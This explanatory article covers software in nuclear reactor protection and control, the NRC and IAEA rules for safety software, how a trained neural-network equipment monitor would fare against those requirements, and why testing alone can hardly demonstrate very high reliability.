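# Software in nuclear power plant control, and what formal proof would demand of machine-learning monitoring

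## What does software do in a nuclear plant, and how does a trained model differ from it?

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms in a reactor core and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* reports 438 operable reactors worldwide in October 2025, and nuclear plants supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2024. Instrumentation and control is the engineering term for the sensors, circuits and computers that measure and control a plant. Some of it is wired circuitry from the 1970s and some is conventional software. More recently, plants have also begun to use models fitted to their own data, mostly to spot failing equipment. The amount of evidence a regulator wants before a plant may rely on any of these depends largely on the job the equipment does.

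### Protection, control and monitoring

Protection equipment shuts the reactor down automatically (a trip, or scram) when a measured value crosses a limit. For nearly all of its life, this equipment does not need to act.

Control equipment works continuously, adjusting valves, pumps and control rods to hold reactor power, pressure and water level near their targets. It acts far more often than protection equipment. Canada's CANDU reactors have used control computers since their prototype. The control system of a 600-megawatt CANDU takes in about 1,700 continuous measurements and 1,100 on/off signals, according to *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations*, a 1985 article by Gilbert, a manager at the company that designed the reactors.

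Monitoring equipment gives staff information but does not operate any of the plant's machinery. At Canada's Bruce plants, for instance, a monitoring computer shows operators how close each measurement is to its trip limit. The computer receives its data from the protection channels over optical fibre, which isolates it electrically from them.

Designers keep protection apart from control so that a fault in the control system cannot also disable the shutdown. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a British study group's report on nuclear safety computers, add that this separation allows control equipment to sit in a lower safety class and lets engineers concentrate on protection. They also warn that, while a good advisory system should reduce how often the protection system has to act, a bad one could lead an operator to defeat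 a correct protective action. They therefore want staff to have some way to check the advice before acting on it. This applies equally to a trained model that tells an operator a pump looks healthy.

### One trip, from pressure sensor to control rods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, trains its staff with a chapter called *Reactor Protection System* (2008). The chapter traces a reactor trip relay by relay in a pressurised water reactor built by Combustion Engineering. In this type of plant, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and a tank called the pressuriser controls that pressure.

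Suppose the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop. The plant can no longer carry away the core's heat, so the reactor coolant warms and expands, and its pressure rises. Four transmitters measure the pressure, one for each of channels A to D. In each channel, a comparator keeps current flowing to a set of relays while the measured pressure is below the limit. When channel A's reading reaches the limit, its comparator cuts the current and the relays release.

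Nothing happens to the reactor yet. Four channels make six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and each pair has its own circuit, which stays live until both channels open their contacts. When channel B also reaches the limit, the AB circuit loses power. Its four relays then open contacts in the four control circuits that hold the reactor trip breakers closed, and the breakers open. The control rods, which absorb neutrons, hang from magnetic jacks powered through those breakers. Without current the jacks release, the rods drop into the core and the chain reaction stops.

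The two channels must agree on the same measurement. In an example from the training chapter, steam leaks into the reactor building. Channel A registers high building pressure and channel C registers low steam pressure, but the reactor trips only when channel D also registers low steam pressure.

Electric current holds everything in the non-tripped position, so the reactor shuts down if the system loses all power. Losing one of the four power supplies neither causes nor prevents a trip.

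A plant uses four channels so that technicians can test one while the other three still tolerate a failure. With two channels and a rule that either one can trip the reactor, a single faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. Three channels with a two-out-of-three rule tolerate one failure, whether that channel trips falsely or fails to trip. But to test one of the three, technicians put it in the tripped state, and during the test either remaining channel can shut the plant down alone. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass the one under test and leave the other three working as a two-out-of-three system. The bypass needs a key, and the plant keeps only one key available for each trip function, because the hardware itself would let someone bypass the same function in several channels at once.

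CANDU plants have two independent shutdown systems, each with two-out-of-three voting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes another common layout, "one out of two taken twice", in which four sensors sit in two groups and each group must produce a trip signal. These arrangements guard against separate failures but not against a common-cause failure, in which a single defect is present in every channel. Identical software in every channel is an obvious source of such failures.

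### Safety-related and non-safety equipment

The NRC calls equipment safety-related if it must work to prevent or limit an accident, and this equipment has the strictest requirements. The whole trip chain is safety-related. NRC staff reviewing a trip system under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* examine everything from the sensors to the devices that cut the power, including the software. Most ordinary control and monitoring equipment is not safety-related.

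The safety class of equipment depends on its function. Littlewood and colleagues report that on France's 1,450-megawatt reactors, the equipment that indicates the position of the control rods is in the top class because the protection calculations use rod position, while the equipment that drives the rods in normal operation has no safety classification. A system's class can also change. In January 2026 the NRC amended the licences of Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The amendment letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), reclassifies the plant's redundant reactivity control system from safety-related to non-safety-related.

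British documents use these terms differently. In the 1998 report, "safety systems" are the systems that must work, and "safety-related" equipment has a lesser role.

### How computers came into protection

The trip described above doesn't require a computer. Comparators and relays can carry out all of it with analog electronics, in which a varying voltage or current represents the pressure. According to Nuclear News, all 104 power reactors operating in the United States around 2011 originally had analog instrumentation.

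Canada adopted computer control early. The prototype at Douglas Point had one control computer, and every commercial CANDU station after it had two, one in charge and one ready to take over. Computers were added to the shutdown systems later, in July 1982, when small machines began making some of the trip decisions in the 600-megawatt plants. For the Darlington station, under construction when Gilbert wrote, the designers put all of the shutdown logic on computers.

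France built digital protection into its new series of 1,300-megawatt reactors from the start. Modern Power Systems' *A new spin on digital safety systems* reports that twenty of these units have the first version, beginning with Paluel in 1984. In *Feedback from computerized plants*, Poizat, a former head of the control division in the utility EDF's engineering department, calls France's 34 older 900-megawatt reactors "virtually uncomputerized".

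Britain followed with Sizewell B, which the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Sizewell B* dates to 1995. A 1991 minister's answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* describes a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system without computers. The regulator would not let the primary system's software operate until the utility had made an acceptable safety case for it. Virus Bulletin (1993) put that software at over 100,000 lines of code.

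In the United States, the NRC (2010) approved a computer-based replacement for the 1970s protection equipment at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, two years after the utility applied. It called the replacement the first integrated digital protection system it had approved for a nuclear plant. It had earlier accepted single digital applications, such as valve isolation at Wolf Creek in Kansas. Nuclear Engineering International dates the first two Oconee installations to June 2011 and 2012.

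The latest step came in January 2026, when the NRC (2026) approved a single digital system to replace several analog ones at Limerick. The plant's owner, Constellation, had applied in September 2022. It was the first time the NRC had authorised combining systems this way at an operating plant. Constellation (2026) includes the upgrade in a $5.1 billion investment across Pennsylvania.

According to the NRC's Limerick announcement, "much of today's operating fleet still relies on analog controls", but it gives no percentage. An older estimate by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported by Patel in *The Big Picture*, was that about 40% of the world's reactors had been modernised to include at least some digital equipment. That would include a plant with digital feedwater control and relay-based protection.

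### What a trip program does

Traditional software is a program whose every rule people wrote from a specification and can trace back to it. A trip program is about as plain an example as exists. The sketch below, which is not any plant's actual code, shows one channel of a two-out-of-four system:

```
repeat every 50 milliseconds:
    p = reading from this channel's pressure sensor
    vote = 1 if p >= LIMIT, otherwise 0
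    send vote to the other channels and collect theirs
    if the four votes add up to 2 or more: cut current to the trip breakers
    reset the watchdog timer
```

The watchdog is a separate timer. If the program hangs and fails to reset it in time, the watchdog puts the channel's outputs in a safe state.

Real trip programs also do a good deal of self-checking. The Canadian trip computers of 1982 ran a single loop with no interrupts, so nothing could break into it partway through. On every other pass they processed stored test data instead of live readings to check their own answers, and on every pass they checked that all the parts of the program had run in the right order. The program fitted in a few kilobytes of read-only memory. The Darlington design used the same kind of loop, with one pass every 30 to 100 milliseconds.

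Simplicity helps, but it doesn't guarantee correctness. Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers should expect design mistakes even in fairly short, simple programs, and that because software is discontinuous, success on one input is weak evidence of success on another. Still, an engineer who asks why the sketch above trips at a certain pressure can trace the answer to a named constant and the signed safety analysis that supports it.

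### What a trained model does

A neural network is arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a further constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. People choose the number of layers and units and collect the training examples, but an optimisation procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs examples through the network, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

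A machine-learning monitor is a model fitted to plant data that flags unusual readings or identifies a likely fault, but does not operate equipment. In a small invented example, a network takes 20 readings from around a coolant pump (temperatures, flow, vibration, motor current), compresses them through a layer of 10 units and produces 20 estimates of what the readings should be. Engineers fit its 430 numbers to months of data from a healthy pump. If a bearing later reads 71 °C and the network's estimate is 64 °C, the monitor raises an alarm because of the seven-degree gap, called the reconstruction error.

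A person wrote one rule in this system, the size of gap that triggers the alarm. The model calculates the 64 degrees from all 430 numbers together. No single number represents the rule "at this flow and this load, the bearing should run at 64 degrees", and no one wrote that rule. If the engineers retrain with another month of data, practically all of the numbers change.

Both the trip program and the trained network are deterministic. Once training stops, the network is a fixed formula, and the same 20 readings give the same 20 estimates every time. The NRC's draft guide *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) calls for predictable behaviour, and a frozen network meets the part of its definition that concerns identical inputs and outputs. The definition also refers to known relationships between the states of the system and the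 responses those states require. The specification provides that relationship for the trip program, but the pump model has only its formula, with no independent account of what the right answer would have been.

### Specification and formal proof

A specification states precisely what output a system must give for each input it may receive. The specification for the pressure trip can be written in one line: the system must cut the current if and only if at least two of the four readings are at or above the limit. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set.

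A proof covers every input, which testing cannot do in practice. If each sensor reading can take 4,096 values, the four readings have about 280 trillion combinations, and trying them at one per 50-millisecond pass would take some 450,000 years. A proof of the voting logic needs far fewer checks because the output depends only on whether each reading is below the limit. That leaves 16 cases, and the proof only has to show that the program trips in the 11 where at least two channels vote to trip and does not trip in the other 5.

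The proof does not show that the limit itself is right or that a sensor is measuring the pressure correctly. This matters because, in the judgment of Littlewood and colleagues, mistakes made in setting out the requirements generally have the most serious impact.

No such shortcut is readily available for the pump model, because its estimates change with every reading and a person would first have to specify which combinations of 20 readings count as healthy. Fitting a model to data is appealing partly because nobody has to write that specification.

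## What do the NRC and the IAEA require of safety software?

Few of the American rules that bind a plant's owner mention software. The rules set requirements for protection systems and for the quality of engineering work. Most of the detail about programs is in guides, which an owner may depart from with good reason. The international documents follow a similar pattern. Whether a trained model would be allowed therefore depends both on whether it could comply with a clause and on whether that clause is compulsory.

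### The binding rules

The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50), apply to the whole plant. Criterion 21, as the NRC summarises it, requires protection systems to have high functional reliability in proportion to their safety functions, but it sets no figure for "high". Technicians must also be able to test the system one channel at a time while the reactor is running, to find failures and lost redundancy. Criteria 22 to 24 cover independence between channels, failure into a safe state and separation from control equipment. Criterion 13 is the closest to describing the work of a machine-learning monitor, as it requires instruments that monitor the plant in normal operation and in accidents.

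Appendix B sets 18 quality assurance criteria for safety-related equipment. The NRC's *Test Documentation for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013) explains that they also cover every activity that affects such equipment, from design and purchasing to maintenance and modification. Criterion III, on design control, requires the licensee to verify that a design is adequate through a design review, an alternative calculation or a suitable testing programme. The people who verify the design can't be its designers. Criterion XI requires written test procedures with acceptance limits from the design documents. Criterion XVII requires test records that identify the tester, the observation, the result and the response to any deficiency.

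The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added Appendix B in 1970. Commenters have complained that it does not explicitly cover digital systems or software, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026. Applicants therefore rely on guidance, which they may interpret differently from one another.

The regulation 10 CFR 50.55a(h) legally requires protection systems to meet standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. The applicable standard and edition depend on the plant's age. Owners who applied after 13 May 1999 must meet the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Plants with construction permits from 1971 up to that date may use either IEEE 603 or the 1968 or 1971 edition of its predecessor, IEEE 279. Older plants may keep to the terms of their own licences.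 IEEE 603 covers topics including single failures, quality, independence and testing. Its term "safety system" corresponds to the NRC's "safety-related system", a class that includes protection systems.

A licensee can ask the NRC to authorise an alternative even to this binding text, but must show either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain.

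### How far guidance binds a plant

Regulatory Guide 1.152 is the NRC's main guide to computers in safety-related systems. The NRC issued the current version, Revision 4, in July 2023. The guide endorses, with some exceptions, the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, which adds criteria for programmable digital devices to those of IEEE 603. IEEE (2016) defines such a device as any that relies on software instructions or programmable logic to accomplish a function. That definition covers a neural network whether it runs on an ordinary processor or a custom chip.

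Licensees don't have to comply with the guide, although it is a "rule" for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act. It describes one method that NRC staff will accept, and an applicant may use another if there is an adequate basis for it. But if a plant has made a guide part of its licensing basis, the staff may treat a departure from it as a violation. And when a licensee applies for a change to which the guide is essential, the staff may ask the licensee to follow it or show that another process meets the regulations equally well.

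The same distinction applies to standards that other standards cite. A cited standard is compulsory if the NRC has written it into regulation, and an acceptable method if an NRC guide endorses it. Otherwise it is neither required nor generally accepted, though an applicant can still argue for using it.

In the 2023 draft of Revision 4, the NRC staff went beyond the IEEE text. They wanted watchdog timers to work independently of the processors they monitor, and named a hardware timer as one acceptable way to do this. They also wanted no message from outside a channel's division to be able to change the order in which the channel's program executes its instructions. For hazard analysis, the staff endorsed an IEEE annex that gives two techniques as examples, but they did not endorse the techniques themselves. Fault trees work back from an unwanted event to its causes, and failure modes and effects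 analysis works forward from each part's possible failures. The staff did not endorse the annex on diversity, because the NRC has separate guidance on common-cause failure.

### What a developer must produce

Six more guides cover software development. The NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* announces one of them, and its *Software Requirement Specifications for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013) announces another. Each guide endorses at least one IEEE standard, with exceptions.

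| Regulatory Guide | Subject | IEEE standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.168 | Verification and validation, reviews, audits | 1012-2004, 1028-2008 |
| 1.169 | Configuration management plans | 828-2005 |
| 1.170 | Test documentation | 829-2008 |
| 1.171 | Testing of individual program units | 1008-1987 |
| 1.172 | Requirements specifications | 830-1998 |
| 1.173 | Life-cycle processes | 1074-2006 |

The developer begins with a requirements specification. Under IEEE 830, a specification is complete only if it gives the software's response to every class of input that can occur, including invalid input, in every class of situation. Each requirement must have only one interpretation, and a person or machine must be able to check at reasonable cost that the software meets it. The NRC commissioned guidelines for reviewing these specifications, and the topics they cover include accuracy, robustness, timing,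 security and how people interact with the system.

The trip program sketched earlier would fail this review. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the program never votes to trip, and nothing in the sketch shows whether its designer intended that. A complete specification would include a second requirement for failed sensors.

Once the requirements are set, developers produce a design that divides the work among program modules, then write the code and test it module by module. Verification and validation (V and V) accompanies all these stages. Under IEEE (2004), verification is the check that the products of each activity conform to that activity's requirements, and validation is the check that the software satisfies its intended use. The standard describes independent reviewers as those who do not depend on the developers for technical staff, management or money.

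The amount of checking depends on an integrity level from 1 to 4. The NRC expects level 4, the highest, for all safety system software. Its staff rejected the part of the IEEE test standard that would let a developer argue for a lower level on the grounds that a failure was unlikely. They also refused to let developers lower the level by combining or eliminating documents.

Testing produces a master plan, then designs, cases, procedures and logs, a report on each anomaly and a final summary. If a test finds an error, the record must show the correction and a retest, because any change to a program may introduce new errors. The staff wanted tests to cover recovery from failure as well as normal operation. They also objected to keeping test information only in an automated tool, because they want easy access to it when they reach a safety conclusion.

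A traceability matrix connects these documents. For the trip program it might begin like this:

| Requirement | Code | Test input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to trip at or above the limit | The comparison with LIMIT | One step below the limit | No vote |
| Vote to trip at or above the limit | The comparison with LIMIT | Exactly at the limit | Vote |
| Vote to trip if the sensor has failed | None | Reading of zero | Vote |

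Reviewers can see from the gap in the last row that the program is unfinished. They can also read the matrix from code back to requirements to find code that serves no requirement, which deserves as much suspicion.

Finally, configuration management keeps an identified version of every requirement, program file, test procedure and test record, and controls changes to them. Years later, an inspector should be able to find out which version of the program ran and which tests it passed.

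The NRC says it reviews a digital safety system by examining the design and the development process, and that it does not do an independent design review. The quality of the process therefore counts as evidence in its own right, alongside the test results.

### The IAEA, the IEC and the European regulators

The IAEA sets standards for its member states but does not license plants. Its Safety Requirements use "shall" and its Safety Guides use "should", but a plant has to follow these documents only if its national regulator has adopted them.

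The IAEA's design requirements are in SSR-2/1, revised in 2016, and Requirement 63 covers computer-based equipment. Developers must apply appropriate hardware and software standards throughout the life of the system, and document the whole development process so that others can review it. Experts independent of both the designers and the suppliers must assess the equipment. If the necessary reliability of an essential function cannot be demonstrated with high confidence, the plant must have a diverse means of performing it.

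The IAEA's detailed guidance is in SSG-39, a 2016 guide on instrumentation and control that replaced its 2000 software guide, NS-G-1.1. The life cycle in SSG-39 covers requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation, and would be familiar to an American developer. The NRC described its test guide as consistent with NS-G-1.1. But seven years after SSG-39 appeared, the NRC reported in its 2023 draft that it had identified no relevant international standard on reliability and design quality for programmable devices in safety-related systems.

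European developers often follow IEC 60880, published in 2006 by the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to software for category A functions, the IEC's highest category, which includes reactor trips. It covers programming practice in more detail than the American guides do. For example, it advises developers to keep programs simple and restrict interrupts.

A group of mostly European nuclear regulators and their technical support organisations also publishes a common position, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors*. It sets out, stage by stage, what the members all expect, along with practices they recommend but do not all require.

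### Does any of this require a formal proof?

The American regulations require verification but leave the method open, and a proof could serve as an alternative calculation under Criterion III. The NRC's 2023 draft doesn't mention formal proof, and its companion guide on test documents relies on testing and traceability. An applicant could still offer a proof, since NRC staff accept other methods that have an adequate basis.

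The international documents, including SSG-39 and IEC 60880, also permit formal methods for specifying and verifying software but do not require them for approval. Under the common position's chapter on formal methods, regulators give no credit merely for using one. The applicant has to show what specific evidence the method contributed. An individual regulator can require more, as Canada's did when it required mathematical verification of Darlington's shutdown software.

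This caution is justified because a developer who has a proof must still show that the specification is right, that the compiled program matches the one proved and that the hardware works. Most of the documents in the chain would be necessary even with a proof.

### A frozen neural network against the clauses

Suppose engineers train the pump network from the earlier example and then freeze its 430 fitted numbers. If the network only advises staff and is not safety-related, most of these clauses do not apply to it. The main concern is then to keep it from interfering with anything else, and the NRC's 2023 draft calls for enough independence to prevent faults in non-safety equipment from spreading beyond it.

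The requirements change if the plant relies on the network. The draft would let a plant use self-diagnostics, which are functions that check the system's own health, to reduce or eliminate some periodic tests of a protection channel. The diagnostics must meet the same acceptance criteria as the manual test and must not add complexity to the safety-related system. They need the same safety classification as the system they check, unless they are physically, electrically and communicationally independent of it. A network that performed these diagnostics inside a protection system would have to meet the whole chain of requirements.

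It could easily meet the requirements for predictable and repeatable operation. Each pass takes 400 multiplications, 400 additions and a few comparisons, whatever the readings are, so the running time is easy to bound. The developers would need to fix the order of operations, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order on different runs. That may alter the last digits of a result, and the draft's definition of "repeatable" requires consistent output under the same conditions. Watchdogs and redundant hardware would work as they do for any other program. Independence between channels might be harder to achieve, because a model that compares sensors across all four channels needs data from all of them.

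**Complete requirements** are the first serious difficulty. Somebody would have to write the specification that the pump model lacks, giving the right response to every class of readings. A developer might instead set a requirement for overall performance, such as catching 95% of bearing faults a week before failure with at most one false alarm a month. Engineers can test that, given enough recorded faults. But it doesn't specify how the monitor should respond to any particular set of readings, and IEEE 830 defines completeness by classes of input.

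The developer could also declare the trained formula to be the specification. The code would then comply almost automatically, and the main question would be whether the formula describes a healthy pump.

Using numbers fitted to data does not by itself disqualify safety software. Thermal engineers fit formulas to experiments on heated rods to predict when boiling will stop cooling the fuel properly, and the protection computers at some Combustion Engineering plants evaluate such a formula during operation. The NRC accepts these formulas within a stated range of conditions, with a margin derived from the scatter in the data. But they have far fewer constants and variables than the pump network, and they come from experiments planned to cover the range, while the pump data cover only the conditions that occurred at the plant that year.

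A traceability matrix can link the requirement "detect bearing faults" to the network as a whole and to a set of tests, but not to a part of the network, because all 430 numbers contribute to detecting them. If the owner adds a requirement about motor faults and retrains the network, every earlier test result is open to doubt. For the trip program, a reviewer can often show that a change in one module does not affect the others.

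The developer could instead trace the numbers back to their origin by keeping the training data, the starting values and the training program under configuration control. This is feasible and would let someone rebuild the network, but it would not explain why the numbers are right. The training program would also count as a development tool. IEEE 7-4.3.2 lets developers either validate a tool or use it so that V and V will catch its mistakes. Validating the training program would not help much, because even a bug-free program can produce a poor model from poor data.

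**Code review** loses most of its value for a similar reason. A reviewer can read the few lines that multiply and add, and will probably find them correct. But the 430 numbers determine the behaviour, and no reviewer can compare a weight of 0.0371 with a requirement.

The source of the difficulty is clearest in **test coverage**, which measures how much of a program a set of tests runs. A single set of readings runs every line of this network, so the measure reaches 100% after one test and is uninformative. A finer measure records which of the ten middle units are switched on, meaning their output is above zero. Ten units have at most 1,024 on-off patterns, so testers could cover every pattern that occurs. Within each pattern, the network reduces to a simple linear formula.

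Each test would still need an expected result, because the NRC's guide calls for acceptance criteria. For data from the healthy pump, the estimate should match the reading. For fault data, the expected result is an alarm, but a plant may have recorded only a handful of bearing faults. For readings that no pump has yet produced, nobody independently knows what the result should be.

A patient engineer could analyse even this tiny network completely and still be unable to establish its requirements and expected results, because it has no specification. A larger network would make the patterns harder to cover, but the missing specification is a greater obstacle than size or opacity, and it would also obstruct a formal proof.

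### Proposed changes

In December 2025 the NRC proposed to replace the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 with the 2018 one (*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018*, 2025). Applicants for new plants would have to use the 2018 edition starting 30 days after a final rule is published, and existing plants could choose it when they upgrade their equipment. The 2018 edition adds a clause on common-cause failure, but the NRC would make only its first sentence binding, which requires the design and development to address such failures. Other standards that IEEE 603 cites would not become law, so the software criteria of IEEE 7-4.3.2 would remain guidance. The comment period ended on 17 February 2026, and the 1991 edition stays in force until a final rule takes effect.

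The licensing proposal of July 2026 is much broader. It runs to 553 pages and contains 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count. It follows a May 2025 executive order requiring the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The main item for software is a new Appendix T, which would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The NRC modelled Appendix T on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers.

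Appendix T would explicitly require applicants to document, manage and control software throughout its life cycle if it performs a safety function in a digital item, or if engineers use it to analyse or verify a design. Applicants would also choose appropriate software engineering standards, and could match the strictness of quality assurance to the safety importance of each item. Only repeat plants would qualify. The application would have to identify a reference plant of the same design, already built and operated, and could not change the classification, design or method of operation of its equipment. An owner who used a neural network where the reference plant had a conventional program would probably fall outside these limits. Any applicant under Appendix T would still have to translate the design requirements into specifications and verify and validate the result.

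The proposal would also loosen the binding requirements themselves. Applicants could deviate from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption, and licensees could use numerical risk estimates to show that a plant change needs no prior NRC approval.

Under a further provision, licensees could change the analytical methods in their safety reports without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved their programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The NRC defines a model's credibility here as the level of trust in its ability to make accurate predictions for its intended use. A trained network could be judged by that standard far more easily than by IEEE 830. However, the provision covers models and simulations that support regulatory decisions, and does not provide a way to approve software that runs in a protection system.

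The NRC (2026) announced the package on 1 July 2026, with a 45-day comment period to follow publication in the Federal Register. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, reports that the group has filed comments and urged the NRC to check for contradictions with several overlapping proposals. If the Commission adopts the package, Appendix B will stay in force alongside Appendix T and will apply to every plant that does not qualify for the alternative or does not choose it.

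## How reliable must a protection system be, and can testing show it?

Criterion 21 requires protection systems to be highly reliable but gives no number. To quantify reliability, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act when the plant needs it. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the system would miss, on average, one needed trip in every thousand.

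### Targets and the limit on claims

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment in any industry, sets out a common scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives their ranges for equipment that seldom has to act, as Liu and Ma of Idaho National Laboratory list them in the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026). The last column gives the number of failure-free tests that would show a system to be better than the weaker end of its range, as derived below.

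| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests needed (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |

These levels are separate from the IEEE integrity levels described earlier.

Analysts used American plant records from 1984 to 1995 to estimate how often analog protection equipment fails. By their estimate, in 10,000 demands a pressure transmitter fails about 1.2 times, the circuit that processes its signal 1.6 times, the comparator 5.4 times and a relay 0.25 times. One channel therefore fails about 8.5 times in 10,000 demands, or close to 1 in 1,000. The comparator estimate, the largest of the four, draws on ample data, with 55 failures in 102,094 demands.

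Nobody has comparable data for software. The NRC report says analysts sometimes use a generic value of 1 in 10,000 per demand and treat it as the lowest failure probability anyone may claim, especially for software that several channels share. Liu and Ma give the figure in their account of Nordic research on digital systems and call it conservative. The figure is a convention for situations without data, and no NRC regulation contains it.

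American reactors had about 340 unexpected trips from 2016 to 2023, or about 42 a year. If each trip had depended on a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands, one trip would fail about every 235 years on average.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a system's true probability of failure on demand is p, and testers give it n demands, chosen independently and in the proportions in which they arise in real operation. Each demand succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a system with failure probability p, or anything worse, to have at most a small chance a of passing. That requires

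(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a, and therefore n ≥ ln(1/a) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/a) / p.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) almost equals p when p is small. For a target of 1 in 10,000 and a = 0.01 (99% confidence), ln(100) is 4.605, so the testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure. At 95% confidence, about 30,000 are enough.

The 99% means that a system that fails more often than once in 10,000 demands would pass the test less than one time in a hundred. The probability that a system that has passed is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test, so it need not be 99%.

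A system must be much better than its target to have a fair chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has only a 1% chance. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 63%, and at 1 in a million it is a little over 95%. If one failure occurs, the testers could in principle keep the program and extend the test to about 66,400 demands with no further failure. In practice the developers would correct the defect, and because the corrected program is a new one, the count would start again at zero.

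Simulated testing on this scale is feasible. If each demand takes ten minutes to simulate, 46,000 of them take 320 days on one test rig, or about a month on ten. Real demands are too rare to provide the same evidence. Even if the same program had correctly handled all of the 340 American trips in eight years, that record would support a claim of only about one failure in 74 demands. At 340 trips every eight years, 46,000 would take more than a thousand years.

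The same rule limits what recorded faults can show about a machine-learning monitor's detection coverage, the share of real faults that it catches in time. To support a claim that it misses no more than 1 bearing fault in 100, the monitor would have to catch all of 459 recorded faults, and few plants have records of nearly that many.

### What makes a demand realistic

Software's probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand contains a condition that triggers a defect. Some engineers object to giving software a probability at all, because it doesn't wear out and a defective line of code fails every time its triggering conditions occur. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But the plant supplies the program's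 inputs more or less at random, so its failures occur at random too.

The test demands therefore have to resemble the real ones. For the loss of feedwater described earlier, each test would feed the system every sensor reading over the whole event, with realistic noise, and the starting power and the speed of the pressure rise would vary between tests. Running the same simulated event 46,000 times would provide little more evidence than running it once.

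A mistake in the mixture of events can invalidate the result. Suppose 1 real demand in 5,000 combines a pressure rise with a stuck sensor, the program always fails on that combination, and the testers never thought of it. The true probability of failure is then at least 1 in 5,000, twice the target, yet the program could pass all 46,000 tests. More tests from the same generator would not reveal the problem.

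Testers also need to know the correct output for each test. For a trip system, a second program can check each output against the specification. Each demand must also start from a representative internal state. A protection computer may run for months before it has to act, and a ten-minute test would not reveal a counter that overflows slowly. The Canadian trip computers make this requirement easier to meet because their single fixed loop keeps little history that could affect the next result.

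### Why testing fails for more demanding targets

Some systems must work continuously, so their targets are set per hour instead of per demand. For an aircraft's flight controls, the usual target is around one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 99% confidence, the rule above requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would still need more than 50 years.

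Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion for a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

They also examined a possible shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers test a program and fix each bug, and then extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures implied that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment,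 the time to find the last required bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond any data.

Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for reactors. Testing can support very high reliability if inputs arrive rarely and testers can run them much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must check every answer.

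Butler and Finelli call anything better than one failure in 10 million hours "ultrareliability", and they considered it beyond the reach of testing. A reactor trip system meets that definition to some extent. An American reactor trips unexpectedly about once every two years, so a trip system that fails once in 10,000 demands would miss a trip about once in 200 million hours of operation. Engineers can support the 1 in 10,000 figure with a year of simulation only because it is a rate per demand, which lets them skip the hours between demands. A target of 1 in 10 million per demand would take 46 million tests, which would put it as far out of reach as the flight controls.

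Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that engineers can justify a higher level of reliability by combining failure-free testing with evidence from debugging trends, models of a system's structure and good engineering practice. They argued that even this combined evidence cannot justify the ultra-high levels that some systems need.

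A Bayesian calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor starts with no reason to prefer one failure rate over another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. Averaging over all the rates still possible, the chance that it survives another t hours is

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = t / 2t = 1/2,

where λ is the failure rate. A thousand failure-free years therefore buy only an even chance of a thousand more. An assessor with strong grounds for optimism at the start can conclude more, but most of the conclusion then comes from those grounds and not from the test.

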